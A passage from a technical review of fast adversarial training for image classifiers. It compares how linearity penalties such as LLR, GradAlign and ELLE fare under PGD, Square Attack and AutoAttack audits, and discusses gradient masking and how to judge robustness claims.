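A linearity penalty discourages the network from bending the loss surface in ways that mislead FGSM, because any such bend also adds to the linearity error. The network then has to lower its loss by making that surface less steep.

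### Bending that random checks miss

GradAlign and ELLE check linearity only at random points, and in an image with thousands of pixel values these are poor places to look. To see why, stretch the one-pixel sine example over a whole image. Let s be the vector of gradient signs, d the number of pixel values, and t the fraction of the way from the image to the FGSM example:

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+3\sin(\pi t),\qquad t=\frac{s^{\top}\delta}{d\,\varepsilon}$$

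FGSM lands at t = 1, where the loss hasn't risen, and misses the peak of 3 at t = ½. At a random point in the box, the pixel changes mostly cancel out, so t is usually close to zero. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√(3d), which is 1/96 for a CIFAR-10 image. The sine is practically a straight line in that range. The gradients at the image and at the random point have the same direction, so GradAlign's penalty is zero and ELLE's is negligible, even though single-step training on this loss would fail completely.

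LLR's search would find the bend. The gradients at the image and at the random start differ only slightly, but a full-length sign step uses only the signs of the difference, so it still reaches a corner of the box, where the linearity error is 9.4. GradAlign would also detect the bend if it computed its second gradient at the FGSM example, where the cosine with the gradient at the image is −1.

In recorded collapses, the loss curves in many directions at once, so gradient alignment at random points falls. This is presumably why such crude penalties usually work. But a low penalty during training is weak evidence of robustness, so a developer still has to test the finished network by attacking it.

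### Five symptoms and a missing one

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two that didn't rely on masking. They list five symptoms of masked gradients:

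- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack gets stuck.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed, although it could replace the picture altogether.
- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 points per image, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
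- A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

Catastrophic overfitting produces the reverse of the first symptom, because the single-step attack fails against a collapsed network while PGD succeeds. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore also counts a large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and stronger attacks as a sign of masking, since such a gap means that the gradient at the image isn't a useful guide.

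Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might miss some cases, but later papers used it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five symptoms. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, one version of it raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.9% to 60.4%. Averaging the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each attack step reduced accuracy to 42.6%, lower than without the defence. The fast methods compared here use randomness only in training, so this kind of masking doesn't apply to them. But the counterexample shows that a network can have none of the symptoms even when its measured robustness comes from masking.

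### What each kind of attack can reveal

Extra steps strengthen an attack when the loss curves but its gradients still lead to an adversarial example. In Pan's experiments, a network on the verge of collapse kept 86% accuracy against a three-step attack but not against PGD-10. Random restarts help when the loss curves sharply close to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues put a small random step before the single gradient step, the error rate of their gradient-masked ImageNet network rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the image was a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

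Neither remedy helps if the attack maximizes the wrong objective. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations, and they consider the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

**Other attack losses.** Cross-entropy has two weaknesses as an attack objective. The loss gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident, and the highest loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Suppose one perturbation lowers the correct class's probability to 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The loss is 1.20, but the answer is still correct. Another perturbation leaves the correct class at 0.45 and raises one wrong class to 0.50. The loss is lower, at 0.80, but the answer is wrong. Attacks that target each wrong class in turn find perturbations of the second kind.

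Measured accuracy can differ greatly between the two attacks. One network in Croce and Hein's audit kept 89.5% accuracy under their version of PGD with cross-entropy and 0.0% under the version that targets wrong classes. A moderate gap doesn't necessarily indicate gradient masking, because it can arise even when the gradients are accurate.

Misleading gradients can't affect gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends these attacks mainly as a test for gradient masking. They should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, both on average and on each image, so if they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. In Croce and Hein's audit, one defence kept 32.3% accuracy under the stronger of the two PGD attacks but only 20.4% under Square Attack.

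Gradient-free attacks search weakly, so the failure of one is little evidence that a network is robust. Another network in the audit kept 66.8% accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack, almost exactly the 66.9% its developers reported, but the full AutoAttack suite lowered it to 26.9%.

An attacker can also use a transferred attack, which computes adversarial examples on another network and tries them on the target. Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet network, which had masked gradients, misclassified about 36% of single-step examples made on undefended networks, but only 27% of those made on itself. The higher error on transferred examples revealed the masking, and making those examples required no knowledge of the target's gradients.

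Surviving transferred attacks does not show that a network is robust either. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples made for several other networks, which lowered the error under the worst transferred attack from 40.8% to about 34%. Iterative attacks with access to the newly trained networks still succeeded about as often as before. Neither AutoAttack nor Pan and Yao's benchmark includes transferred attacks.

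### LLR under stronger attacks

Qin and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with increasingly strong attacks. They maximized differences between class scores rather than cross-entropy, and they reduced the step size during some attacks, which they found especially helpful against masked gradients. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 2.18 points from the weakest attack to the strongest for LLR (53.32% to 51.14%) and by 5.64 points for adversarial training (54.43% to 48.79%).

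Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might be hiding some adversarial examples. But their strongest attack, unlike the weaker ones, targeted every wrong class, which can change more predictions even if no examples are hidden. A small drop in accuracy isn't unique to linearity penalties either. On the same architecture, switching from a 20-step sign attack to the strongest attack reduced it by 2.2 points for TRADES, 3.1 for LLR and 8.0 for adversarial training.

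AutoAttack gives a better test because Croce and Hein developed it independently of LLR. They ran it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with these results at 8/255:

| Training | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| CURE, wide network | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
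| FGSM, random start | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Free training | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.64% | 51.95% | 41.47% |
| PGD-7 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

LLR's score is one of the few that AutoAttack didn't lower. Qin and colleagues had already used a heavier attack, with 180 runs of 200 steps for each image. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, leaves accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than the full set does on all five networks, as expected if gradients are useful to an attacker. LLR's accuracy under all four attacks together is only 0.01 points lower than under targeted PGD alone, so the other three attacks broke just one image in 10,000 that targeted PGD had missed.

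This is strong evidence that LLR made that network robust without masking, but it doesn't cover the fast version of LLR. The audited network matches the one that Qin and colleagues trained with 15 search steps, which took more computation than PGD-10 training. The result for their two-step CIFAR-10 network is encouraging, since its accuracy fell only from 46.5% under the untargeted attack to 44.5% under the strongest one. Croce and Hein's audit didn't include the ImageNet network behind the claimed fivefold speed-up.

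### GradAlign under AutoAttack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack to check that GradAlign doesn't benefit from gradient masking. They trained in half precision but ran all their attacks in single precision, because rounding errors in the gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

At a radius of 8/255, GradAlign's robust accuracy fell from 47.6% under PGD-50 with ten restarts to 44.54% under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy of FGSM training with a random start fell from 45.1% to 42.80%. GradAlign kept most of its lead, and drops of two to three points are normal at this radius for networks whose robustness is real.

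At 16/255, GradAlign fell 8.3 points, from 28.9% to 20.56%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe this as the same tendency, but the loss is more than a quarter of the PGD score. The most likely cause is the larger radius rather than GradAlign, because PGD-10 training shows a similar gap. It scored 33.2% under PGD-50 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments and 24.8% under AutoAttack in those of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who used a similar network and schedule. This comparison across two studies is rough, but it suggests that PGD scores at 16/255 are about eight points too high for both methods.

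### Warning signs in the benchmark

Pan and Yao attacked every network with PGD and AutoAttack, so their results show which methods have an unusual gap. These are the CIFAR-10 averages:

| Training | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Gap, PGD-50 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
| GradAlign | 53.57% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 4.9 |
| N-FGSM | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.3 |
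| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |
| ELLE | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 14.7 |

The gap is about 4.5 to 6.3 points for all the fast methods except SSAT and ELLE. PGD training with weight averaging has a smaller gap, so testing with PGD makes the fast methods look slightly better by comparison.

SSAT is a single-step method that chooses a different perturbation length for each image. Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 PGD steps lowered its accuracy by less than a point, so a developer who only added steps would have concluded that the attack had converged. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another 13 points. The standard deviation under AutoAttack was only 1.55 points, so the problem affected all three networks. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap between SSAT's PGD and AutoAttack accuracy was no larger than that of PGD training with weight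 averaging, and the benchmark doesn't explain the difference.

ELLE's results have a different pattern. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.46 ± 25.27%, and a standard deviation that large can't come from three similar networks. Pan and Yao don't list the individual runs, but the mean and standard deviation nearly determine them. If two runs scored a and the third scored b, then

$$\frac{2a+b}{3}=32.46,\qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt3}=25.27\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx47.05,\; b\approx3.28$$

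This reading is an inference, not a published result, and it uses the usual formula for the sample standard deviation. Other combinations of scores are possible, but all include a run above 47%. If no run scored higher than 50.5%, the best average in the benchmark, the weakest run must have scored between 3.3% and 3.6%.

The same calculation for the other attacks gives a consistent picture of the weak network:

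| Attack | Published result | Two runs (inferred) | Third run (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| CR Attack | 39.77 ± 12.77% | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 47.1% | 3.3% |

The two healthy networks have an ordinary gap of about five points and are nearly as robust as N-FGSM's. The third looks acceptable under PGD-10 but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Its accuracy also kept falling as the number of PGD steps rose, a clear warning sign that was absent in SSAT's networks.

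If the inference is right, ELLE's penalty failed to prevent masking in one of three runs. This can happen when the penalty is too weak or is computed only at random points. ELLE's gaps on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet were normal, at 5.1 and 6.1 points. The benchmark's use of PGD-10 accuracy to choose checkpoints may have contributed to the problem, because it can select a network that only appears robust under PGD-10 over an earlier checkpoint that was truly robust but less accurate under that attack.

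### When to trust a fast method

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists a best known accuracy for each model beside its AutoAttack score, because another attack sometimes finds more adversarial examples.

The following evidence is reasonable grounds for trusting a robustness result when choosing between training methods. Each network should keep substantial accuracy under AutoAttack at the radius of interest, and developers should report every run, because an average can hide one with no robustness. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack should be close to that of a PGD-trained network under the same conditions. Gradient-free attacks should succeed on almost no images where gradient attacks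 fail. If a result still looks surprisingly good, someone should design an attack specifically for that method.

LLR's 15-step CIFAR-10 network meets most of this standard, but it is only one network. Two independent studies found normal gaps for GradAlign at 8/255. Each network trained with ELLE must be checked individually. SSAT's PGD scores on CIFAR-10 are not credible.

None of this proves robustness, which would require a lower bound on accuracy that holds for every perturbation in the box. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Croce and Hein's audit includes one network with such a bound, trained on MNIST so that its robustness could be verified. Its certified accuracy is 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The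 LLR, GradAlign and ELLE networks have only an accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.
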